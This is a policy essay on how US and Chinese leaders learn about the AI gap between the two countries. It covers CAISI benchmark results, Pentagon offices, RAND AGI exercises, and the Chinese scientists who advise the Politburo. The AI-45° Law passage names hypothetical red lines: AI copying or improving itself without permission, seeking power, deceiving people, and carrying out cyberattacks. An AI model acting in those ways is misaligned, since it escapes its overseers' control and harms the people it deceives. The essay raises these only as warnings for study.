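CAISI published its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and for GLM-5.2 in July. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 roughly between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks on software inside the Chrome browser, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%.

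The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) helped evaluate Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench. It did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 of them on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

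Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it access. They cautioned that their overall estimate of its hacking ability came from a single benchmark.

An official short of time might read only the opening lines of each report:

| Model and date of report | Estimated gap | Main message |
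|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | None in months | DeepSeek lags in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | None in months | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About 8 months | The most capable Chinese model so far, and cheaper to use than similar models |
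| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | About 6 months overall and 4 in hacking, judging by the release dates of the American models it matched | Probably the best open-weight model in the world at its release |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | None in months | Well below the best models at hacking, but above GLM-5.2 |

The fall from eight months to six is weak evidence that China was catching up. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 on abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done badly, and GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro on PortBench.

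### Estimates from outside government

Outside estimates vary even more. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) carries a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that put Chinese AI 3 to 12 months behind. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that, by one index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match a closed American model.

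Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes a score instead of a lag. In late October 2026 it ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth in the world, three points behind the best American model (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model also came out ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By early December, EconoTimes put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, probably mostly because newer American models had come out. A president could therefore have heard in October that China had almost caught up, and six weeks later that it was well behind.

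Artificial Analysis also placed a DeepSeek model second in the world on cybersecurity, but CAISI had found that hacking was one of the subjects in which Chinese models were furthest behind. The two testers used different benchmarks and probably different DeepSeek models, so both results may be right.

### How one choice changes the gap

CAISI's results for V4 Pro can show a small gap or a large one, depending on which benchmarks are averaged. The first row below averages scores on four exam-style benchmarks, one in science and three in mathematics. The second averages scores on tests of hacking, rewriting programs and solving abstract puzzles.

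| Benchmarks averaged | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style science and mathematics | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| Hacking, PortBench and abstract puzzles | 41% | 56% | 76% |

V4 Pro is slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 in the first row and 15 points behind in the second. The first row probably understates the differences between the models, because a test can't separate them well when they all score above 90%. V4 Pro was level with American models that were about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but CAISI found it level with one that was eight months old.

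The size of the gap also depends on which American models are used for comparison. Kimi K3's ExploitBench score was about 25 points below the one CAISI had published for Mythos Preview two weeks earlier. The joint assessment instead compared it with a group of top American models that averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*), which widened the gap to 44 points. The assessment didn't name those models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. The test setup may also have changed between the two reports, since GLM-5.2's score rose from 21% to 24%.

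Cost comparisons depend on similar choices. In September 2025, NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, based on one American model that did similar work for 35% less. When CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost, it excluded American models that were significantly weaker on public benchmarks or significantly more expensive per token. That left only GPT-5.4 mini, and V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. The comparison counted only tasks that both models solved, so it left out the cost of failed attempts.

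### Measurement and advocacy

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, and its reports can read like advertising. In the September 2025 release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted." The evidence for the first claim was that American models clearly led on most benchmarks, by more than 20% in DeepSeek's two weakest subjects. The release included some of that evidence, but an official who heard only Lutnick's summary would think China was barely competing.

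The best reply is that CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results, and that it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science test. It has also published findings that don't help American companies, such as V4 Pro's low cost. None of the four later evaluations opens with a quotation from a politician.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, which shows that it didn't pick them to make V4 Pro look bad, but not that they were the right ones. A tester can choose hacking in good faith because the White House worries about it, and still report a larger gap than a tester who chooses mathematics.

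Politicians can also have reasons to stress how good Chinese models are. In a report calling for action against these models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called their performance "near-frontier" and attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities taken from American models. The models had improved in the 14 months since Lutnick spoke, but the two descriptions also suited different arguments, since Lutnick was praising American AI and the committee was warning that cheap Chinese models were spreading through the economy.

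### What a lag in months leaves out

Developers can weaken a model before they release it. Moonshot announced that it had deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write attacks before releasing the weights (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Even a perfect test of the released model would therefore understate what Moonshot can build. CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro also compared only publicly released models, so it doesn't show how far the best private American model is ahead of the best private Chinese one.

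The tests also leave out computing power. CAISI ran V4 Pro on advanced chips in the cloud, which is the right way to measure the model but doesn't show how many copies China could run. If two states had equally good models but one had ten times as many chips, that state could run ten times as many agents, even though the measured lag would be zero. Chips also affect the lag itself, because training requires them. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, China's immature chips and a crackdown on training with the output of American models.

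A good test score also doesn't mean that armed forces will deploy a model. According to a translation published by Huxiu, CNAS judged Chinese models good enough to support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but found that their energy needs and slow responses had kept the armed forces from deploying them widely.

The measured lag also doesn't show whether AGI would be decisive. Eight months would matter enormously if the first state with AGI could disable its rival's weapons within weeks, but less if armies needed five years to make use of AGI, because the second state would have time to catch up. Reporting the lag in months nevertheless makes AI sound like a race with a finish line. A president who already believes AGI would be decisive may hear "eight months behind" as evidence for that belief. The briefing would then amplify the belief even if the briefer repeated CAISI's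 figure exactly.

### Who should do the testing

CAISI may not remain the government's main tester. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A director who started in April 2026 lost the job within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. In August, Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

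Two former officials told the reporter that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House or the technology industry could get CAISI to soften its findings. Others think being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen. Test results might reach the president sooner, but the public would have no way to compare what he hears with the data.

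Trump's June 2026 order gave the NSA the leading role in testing. The NSA, the Treasury and the civilian cyber agency had to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities by August 1, a deadline that Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* calculated from the order. The NSA director uses the results to help decide which models the order covers. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, NIST's director only has to be consulted on the tests' design.

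Other lawyers disagree about how much this changes. Ropes & Gray (2026) called it a significant choice to have an intelligence agency lead the evaluation of commercial AI. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) still expected CAISI to play a meaningful part because so much of the expertise is there. By late August, a senior NSA official wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't say which companies were in the voluntary testing program (DiMolfetta, 2026).

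The NSA is well qualified to test Chinese AI models. Its staff know how real attacks on computer networks succeed, and it can use classified test questions, which developers can't train a model on. It could also combine test results with secret intelligence about the Chinese laboratory that built the model. The program relies on developers to share unreleased models voluntarily, which Chinese companies have little reason to do, but the NSA can download their open-weight models without asking.

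OpenAI and others in the industry want a civilian agency to do the evaluations, according to Horizon. Companies may simply prefer a small office that has no power over them. But a civilian tester can publish its methods and let outsiders find mistakes, as CAISI did with V4 Pro. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for verifiable evidence over "institutional faith," and outsiders would have to take a secret NSA score largely on trust.

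A civilian agency could also test for more than hacking. CAISI and Scale have built a benchmark of 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses, and NIST launched a separate testing platform in July, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). The Energy Department's national laboratories are another option. Horizon notes that they already have scientists, supercomputers and secure facilities, so they could keep test questions secret and test models on subjects the NSA knows less about.

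## Long-range assessment in the Pentagon and exercises on AGI

The Pentagon had a small office that could have assessed how much a lead of several months in AI would matter in a war, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it closed in March 2025.

### Net assessment

A net assessment compares two rivals' forces, doctrine and long-term trends over years or decades. Analysts ask how each side would react to what the other does, and they judge a new weapon only by the advantage that remains after the rival has adapted to it.

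Suppose America builds AGI first and China follows eight months later. American forces need 36 months to reorganize around it, and Chinese forces need 24. China's military would then be using AGI 32 months (8 + 24) after America first built it, four months before America's military. These numbers are invented, and AGI might speed up the reorganizing. But a president who hears only that America is eight months ahead can't tell from that that China's military might be the first to use AGI.

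The Office of Net Assessment began this work in 1973 and typically looked 20 to 30 years ahead. Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked in the office, defended it in CNAS (2025). By his account, it had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, and it anticipated China's military challenge several decades early. Krepinevich also wrote the office's best-known study of technology, a 1992 paper on precision weapons, sensors and computers. He concluded that such technologies transform war only when armed forces also change how they organize and fight. If the same is true of AGI, it is less likely to be a sudden wonder weapon, but whoever reorganizes first could still gain a large advantage.

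Outsiders can't fully check the office's record. According to The New York Times (2025), it often took on high-risk research that others in the Pentagon were unlikely to attempt, and some of this produced no immediate results. The newspaper also quotes the political scientist Eliot Cohen, who wrote that some of the office's studies went to only one or two readers. The remembered successes are therefore mostly the ones its admirers chose to describe. The office could also have written about AGI for a defense secretary without anyone else knowing.

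Hegseth's memo of March 13, 2025, reassigned the Office of Net Assessment's staff and canceled related contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). The Independent reported that his spokesman, Sean Parnell, told reporters the Pentagon would rebuild the office "in alignment with the Department's strategic priorities." The Dupuy Institute's *The Closing of OSD Net Assessment* (2025), by a former contractor, noted that Hegseth wanted a replacement proposed within 30 days. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argued that the closure would turn the Pentagon toward short-term priorities and make it more likely to misjudge China.

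The Pentagon has since restored the office with a smaller budget, but its standing is unclear. In June 2026 the historians of the Department of Defense (2026) listed Net Assessment among senior posts under "Former and Disestablished Positions". According to the August edition from the Department of Defense (2026), that heading covers both abolished posts and posts that have lost rank, so Net Assessment could be listed there because the revived office has a more junior director.

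Rank matters because a junior director's paper has to pass more superiors, each of whom can soften it. Parnell's promise of alignment also gives the new staff a reason not to question what Hegseth already believes. Losing an independent office could shift beliefs about AGI in either direction. The old office might have warned of a Chinese AGI in the 2030s or explained to the secretary why a lead would not last.

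### The office that puts AI into use

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), by contrast, works to get AI into the armed forces quickly. CDAO's *Leadership* describes the office's head, Cameron Stanley, as leading the faster adoption of data, analytics and AI. He joined from Amazon's cloud computing business.

In August 2025 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the office under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Feinberg's memo presented the move as a way to "drive AI adoption," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The head of the office had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary, so the move put another official between him and the Pentagon's leaders. Hegseth later gave Michael charge of a wider group of innovation agencies, including DARPA,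 which funds high-risk military research, according to the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem*. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.)

The Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the office's mission stayed the same and that the new term covers the same technologies as the old one. The office still runs the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and directing operations.

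It has become harder to tell who holds which job in the Pentagon's frontier AI organization. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the redesigned website names only Stanley and his deputy, Andrew Mapes, and that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs Maven. An anonymous source told Vincent that several other senior posts were empty. The office that oversees the Pentagon's responsible use of AI had also filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

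### Does an adoption office make AI look like equipment?

People who install AI mostly talk about practical problems. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Mapes argued that none of the department's AI would succeed until the department got its "own data house in order." *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a CDAO team streamlining workflows for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. Schub's research would lead us to expect this. People in an adoption office learn about messy data and reluctant users, but little about whether a far more capable machine would change the balance of power.

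A defense secretary who hears mainly from such an office could come to think of AI as useful but slow to install, like a new radio. The office's experience is evidence that armed forces adopt technology slowly, and hearing it accurately would teach him something relevant without necessarily weakening his belief in AGI. But he would be mistaken to take the office's silence about AGI as a judgment that AGI doesn't matter, because assessing AGI was never its job.

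When Stanley announced the new name, however, he described the office's mission as ensuring "decisive military superiority across every domain," according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). This language suggests that the office sees AI as more than ordinary equipment. But press releases often contain bigger promises than engineers would make, and an office that competes for money has a reason to describe its products as decisive.

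But Stanley was describing tools that the office already delivers. If a leader believes that Maven and its successors will bring decisive superiority, he may not see why AGI would be fundamentally different. The office could then strengthen his belief that AI in general is decisive while weakening his interest in AGI. This is a guess about how the language affects readers, and the office's few public statements can't confirm it.

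### The committee on future AI

Congress has ordered a group of senior Pentagon officials to think about AGI specifically. In July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025). By December, congressional negotiators had changed the name to the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee but kept AGI in the text. The provision became law on December 18 as section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen provisions on AI in the act, many meant to speed up adoption.

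The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, four under secretaries and the head of the CDAO. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces their duties, which include:

- writing policy for AI "more advanced than any existing" system, including AI that approaches or achieves AGI;
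- forecasting which technologies could lead to AGI, over several time horizons;
- assessing how rivals may use AI, including any pursuit of AGI, and preparing defenses against it;
- studying how advanced AI would affect military commanders, including whether people could still override it.

These duties come closer to a net assessment of AGI than anything else in public American law or directives. Still, the text doesn't require anyone to assess whether the first state with AGI would gain a decisive advantage, or how long the advantage would last. A committee could describe China's AGI program in detail without addressing either question.

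Its membership may also make it less likely to address the question. The four under secretaries are responsible for research, intelligence, the budget and buying weapons. The law doesn't name the under secretary for policy, who works on strategy toward China, or the director of Net Assessment, though Hegseth can add people. Most of the named members equip, pay for or command forces, so they will probably have more to contribute on computing power and training than on what Beijing would do with a lead.

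The law gave Hegseth until April 1, 2026, to set up the committee, and it is unclear whether he did. The committee must meet at least once every three months, so even if it started on time, it might hold only three meetings before its report is due on January 31, 2027. The deputy secretary must send that report to Congress and publish the unclassified part. Section 1535 doesn't require him to send it to the president, who might hear about it only if Hegseth or an aide raises it. The committee's authority ends on December 31, 2027, so it won't be able to correct its longer-range forecasts.

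### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

In RAND's "Day After AGI" series of exercises, players act as the NSC's Principals Committee. According to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players discuss what a crisis means for national security, consider options that their staffs have supposedly prepared, and recommend one to the president.

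Each session lasts two hours. Girven, who works on the project, says the team ran 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders as players. He puts the total at more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 players per session.

The Two Moonshots scenario has two turns. In the first, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support. The players therefore hear about AGI from an intelligence report and an executive, two of the sources a real president would have.

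RAND ran this scenario six times. Players realized they had to judge technical claims they couldn't easily check, both about the Chinese timetable and about the American company's model. Many wanted the government to be able to assess such claims itself. Players also discussed what was holding American companies back, and often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation. Another idea was to let laboratories use proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

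Players disagreed mainly about how much AGI would be worth to whoever got it first. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Players' views of that advantage also influenced how seriously they considered options that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players more worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's, while those more worried about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

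Players disagreed partly because they meant different things by AGI, and how much time they thought they had depended on what they meant. If one player means a system that can do most office work and another means one that can design weapons no human understands, both may agree that the company has "reached AGI" but give the president opposite advice about whether to act this week.

Carrying out the aggressive response would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures, which also let other agencies challenge a claim. In a real government, a president who already believes that AGI is decisive may therefore act too fast for anyone to show him that he is wrong.

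However, the six runs are weak evidence of how real officials would behave. Predd and his colleagues summarize the players' arguments but don't say how many players took each side. The beliefs and recommendations also appeared together. A player who was already hawkish about China may have adopted the view that AGI is decisive because it supported the policy they wanted.

The scenario also supplies much of the disputed material. It presents a 12-month Chinese program as believable enough to discuss at cabinet level, and a company claims success in the second turn. Players doubted both claims, but they were unlikely to conclude in a two-hour session that AGI was decades away. RAND also supplied the staff options, which limited what players were likely to recommend.

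### Other exercises

A different scenario produces different advice. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND's Viral Uplift exercise led to proposals for better biological surveillance and for monitoring the spread of dangerous AI capabilities. An official who attended only that session could leave more worried about pandemics than about China. The person who chooses the scenario therefore has some of the same power as the person who sets the agenda for the real Principals Committee.

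The longest record comes from a game called Intelligence Rising, in which players explore possible futures for AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games over four years and concludes that AI races are destabilizing and that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe. The lessons draw on many games, but they come from the experience of the people who ran them. A facilitator who expects races to go badly will probably pay more attention to the games in which they do.

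Canada has brought this kind of exercise closer to its leader. In spring 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full day of AI security scenarios with a Canadian think tank. Participants came from government, universities and business, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. Anything that impressed a Privy Council official that day could have reached the prime minister within a week. An exercise can therefore be a vivid way for beliefs about AGI to reach a leader, even though everyone knows the events were invented.

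Discussions without role-play can give participants more room to question the idea of a race. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a September 2025 meeting at the US Capitol of about 80 people from government, national security institutions, industry and elsewhere. Participants warned against treating competition with China as a simple race to AGI, because China was focusing more on spreading AI through existing industries. They also doubted that America needed a Manhattan Project for AI. The speakers defined AGI in very different ways. One meant a vast supply of programmers limited only by computing power, another meant "deception machines," and a third meant a system that speeds up AI research.

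The Capitol meeting was not a random sample of official opinion, because the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger limits on advanced AI, helped organize and pay for it. The institute's involvement may explain the emphasis on preparing for loss of control. Such a group might also have been expected to favor alarming timelines, but participants disagreed widely about them.

### What a real experiment would need

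None of these exercises measured how much a belief about AGI changes an official's willingness to escalate, and there seems to be no published survey experiment with officials that does. Such an experiment could randomly give half the officials a briefing in which the first state with AGI gains a lasting military advantage, and the other half a briefing in which rivals catch up. All of them would then choose a response to the same Chinese program. Random assignment would separate the effect of the belief from the effect of officials' existing views about China.

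The difficulty is finding enough officials. Suppose 30% of those with the second briefing would support sabotage against the Chinese program, and the first briefing raises this to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

That is more than 700 officials, far more than will ever sit on a Principals Committee. If the six Two Moonshots runs were of average size, they had about 80 players in total. A comparison of two groups of 40 would reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 30% to 60%. Even that is too optimistic for a group exercise, because players influence one another and one persuasive person can sway the whole group.

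Players in these exercises face no real consequences, and a larger sample would not change that. A real cabinet member who recommends sabotage could start a war or lose a career. Without those risks, players might be bolder than they would be in office, or more willing to propose a deal with Beijing that would ruin a politician at home. Researchers could at least learn which of these happens by recording officials' choices twice, once in private and once when the officials know that their superiors will read them.

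## Academicians and other scientists who advise China's leaders

By the spring of 2026, the Politburo had devoted two study sessions to AI. Gao Wen lectured at the first, in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning at the second, in April 2025. Both are academicians, or elected members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The party has not published either lecture.

### How a scientist reaches the leaders

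Existing academicians elect new ones, usually for work done over decades, so most members made their names before large language models existed. The academies write consultation reports for the government, and their members can also send internal reference reports and letters to higher-level officials, as other experts do.

Expert committees bring scientists into regular contact with officials. Gao sat on a committee that the government formed in 2018 to help carry out its national AI plan, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). Zheng had been a chief scientist in the 863 Program, which funds strategic technologies, and had advised the state on adopting information technology. By the time party staff needed a lecturer on AI, they probably knew both men well.

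Lance Gore of the National University of Singapore writes in *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2020) that Politburo members can propose topics for study-session lectures in their own fields, as can the General Office, party commissions and major policy institutions. The general secretary presumably makes the final choice, and the party's Central Policy Research Office then appears to vet the lecturer and the text. Hart (2021), in *The CCP's Shifting Priorities*, points out that Xi also chairs many of the commissions that submit topics, so he can influence the list before he approves anything on it.

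Former lecturers told the state newspaper China Daily that their institutions usually had three to six months' notice (Wu, Jiang and Li, 2011, *Where 'top student' has a new meaning*). They said a team wrote the draft and the General Office sent it back for changes. The economist Jia Kang said lecturers could not depart from the final notes. Zhou Dadi, an energy specialist, said lecturers may give their own opinions but have to present competing views and tell the leaders which one is mainstream.

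Zhou's rule could greatly affect advice about AGI. Suppose that 30 of China's 40 most senior AI scientists think AGI is decades away and the other 10 expect it within five years. A lecturer who follows the rule will present the longer forecast as mainstream, even if the 10 include most of the people who train the largest models.

Gore describes a typical session as 80 minutes of lecturing, 30 minutes of questions and discussion, and 10 minutes of closing remarks by the general secretary. The official readout covers little besides these remarks, so it leaves out the scientist's advice. The party sometimes publishes the full closing speech later, though one from November 2015 did not appear until August 2020.

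Officials have also replaced some scholars as lecturers. Gore counted 88 lecturers in Hu Jintao's first term, all of them scholars, whereas Xi invited 35 non-scholars in his own first term. Scientists still lecture, however. Academicians spoke at four of the 24 sessions that People's Daily Online lists between October 2022 and April 2026, on basic research, education, new energy and AI.

### Gao Wen in 2018 and Zheng Nanning in 2025

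Gao works on video compression and computer vision, and directs Shenzhen's Peng Cheng Laboratory, which has links to the military. His lecture came 15 months after the government published its AI plan. He was already advising on that plan, so party staff had an obvious reason to pick him. The session probably served to explain the plan to the people who had to carry it out.

In 2021 Gao co-wrote a paper on technical countermeasures against the security risks of AGI, as ChinaTalk noted. He evidently takes the possibility seriously. But the paper came three years after the lecture, so it can't show that he raised the subject with the Politburo.

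Zheng also comes from computer vision. He helped set up an AI institute at Xi'an Jiaotong University in 1986 and later started a national competition for driverless vehicles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*. From at least 2016 until 2021 he described three challenges for AI: learning without teachers, perceiving and understanding the world as people do, and having self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its own behavior. ChinaTalk's contributor thinks language models have arguably met the first. Someone who thinks this way would probably expect human-level AI to need several scientific advances, and would doubt that a company could reach it just by training a larger model. Zheng has also told scientists not to hype AI or play down its progress.

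ChinaTalk's contributor thought DeepSeek's success was the obvious reason for the 2025 session, but party staff may have chosen the topic before the company became famous. If preparations still took the three to six months that lecturers had described, they began between late October 2024 and late January 2025. DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, near the end of that period.

Readers can compare DigiChina's translation of the first readout with CSET's translation of the second, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

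| | October 31, 2018 | April 25, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lecturer | Gao Wen, Peking University | Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University |
| Topic | The current state of AI and its trends | Strengthening the development and supervision of AI |
| Xi on self-reliance | Core technologies must be "firmly grasped in our own hands" | China must master advanced chips and basic software |
| Xi on applications | Use AI in industry, health care, education, public security and government | "Strongly oriented toward applications," a phrase in the headline |
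| Xi on risk | Analyze and prevent "potential risks" | "Unprecedented risks and challenges," which call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| AGI | No mention | No mention |

In 2018, Xi said AI was having a profound influence on "the structure of international politics and economics." This was the closest he came to discussing AI's effect on the balance of power, but he didn't tie that influence to AGI or to which country builds it first.

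Different translations of the 2025 session could give English-speaking readers different impressions. CSET's translation has Xi telling China to "win superiority" in AI, while Geopolitechs translates the phrase as "gain an advantage." CSET's version also lacks a sentence from the Chinese text in which Xi admitted that China was still weak in basic theory and core technologies. Both differences are probably accidental, but together they make China sound more ambitious and confident in CSET's version. This matters because American officials mostly read such speeches in English.

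Specialists drew different conclusions from the choice of Zheng. Helen Toner of CSET, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, called him an old-school machine learning researcher from outside the areas that were booming. She took the choice as a further sign that the Politburo had no special interest in language models or AGI, at least outwardly. ChinaTalk's contributor thought both lecturers were closer to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who warn that AI could be catastrophic, than to Yann LeCun, who is much less worried.

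Toner has the better evidence. The comparison with Hinton and Bengio depends on Gao's later paper and on fairly general remarks by Zheng, such as calling AI a double-edged sword. But Toner was judging from the speaker's field and a short readout, and a computer vision professor can lecture on language models for 80 minutes if the General Office asks him to.

### Scientists who do talk about AGI

Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, writes openly about AGI. On February 11, 2026, he briefed Premier Li Qiang and other members of the State Council, China's cabinet, at a study session on AI. Kreab's *Weekly China Insight* (2026) gives the session's theme as "AI+," the government's program for putting AI to work across the economy.

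Fourteen months earlier, Zhou and three colleagues had proposed a rule for developing AGI in *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu et al., 2024). The rule is that AI's safety should improve at the same rate as its capability, so that progress follows a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. They think safety has fallen far below that line. They want early-warning thresholds, or "yellow lines," well before the "red lines" that a system must never cross. The red lines cover AI that copies or improves itself without permission, seeks power, deceives people, helps to develop weapons or carries out cyberattacks. They argue that crossing a red line could be irreversible and might threaten humanity's existence.

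The official account of the briefing includes none of this. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026) reports that Li called for large-scale commercial use, better coordination of data, computing power and electricity, and stronger governance. It mentions Zhou in one sentence. Zhou may have kept to the assigned theme, or he may have discussed AGI at length and the editors left it out. He was still interested in AGI the next month, when he spoke about it as a driver of development at a forum in Beijing, according to CDRF, the foundation that runs the forum.

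Zhou's case is also a reason not to read much into the absence of AGI from the Politburo readouts. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a lecturer discussed AGI, and a 90% chance that editors would cut any such discussion from the readout. A readout that doesn't mention AGI should then lower the outsider's estimate only to about 47% (0.45 / 0.95).

A leader who accepts Zhou's warnings will think AGI would be extremely powerful, but may doubt that the country that builds it could control it well enough to use it against others.

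Zhu Songchun wants general AI to be a national goal and doubts that language models will produce it. He left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to lead a new institute for general AI in Beijing. In 2023, as a member of a national advisory body, he proposed that China pursue general AI as it had once pursued nuclear weapons and satellites. He favors machines that learn much from a few examples, unlike language models, which learn from vast amounts of text. A leader who agreed with Zhu on both points could think AGI decisive and still not worry about America's lead, because that leader would doubt that the American companies' language models will produce AGI.

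Zhu's goal was not new to the government. Johnson (2025) notes that the 2017 plan already included the mathematics and theory of data-driven general AI among its research subjects. How much weight Beijing gives that goal is a separate dispute, mostly about what the ministries have done since then.

The best public example of a scientist addressing senior officials is a more cautious speech by the academician Tan Tieniu. He spoke to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, on October 26, 2018, five days before Gao's lecture. The committee has much less power than the Politburo, but the text of his speech is public. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* reports that Tan opened by praising Xi for pointing out the direction for AI. According to CCAS's *NPC Standing Committee Has Study Session on AI*, he then told the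 legislators to recognize that reshaping traditional industries with AI would be long and arduous, and to "rationally set AI development goals." He also said China should develop its own core technologies.

Gao may have told the Politburo much the same as Tan that week: that AI mattered a great deal and would take a long time. This is a reasonable guess, because Tan is also a computer vision specialist and was then a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. But Gao spoke four years before ChatGPT, when few scientists anywhere expected AGI soon.

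### Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and the difference between access and influence

Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is one of the leading Chinese members of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and foreign scientists discuss how to prevent catastrophes caused by AI. Xi has sent him a personal letter of high praise, which ChinaTalk's contributor cites as a sign that Xi listens to scientists who worry about AI. But Yao is also famous for training several generations of Chinese computer scientists, and Xi could have praised him for that alone. The letter is good evidence that Xi respects Yao, but not that he shares Yao's fears about AI.

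Xue Lan, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua, has had more direct access. He has lectured at three Politburo study sessions, most recently on emergency management in 2019, but none of them was on AI. He was also the lead author of a report that called AI safety a "global public good," meaning something that benefits every country and no country can supply alone.

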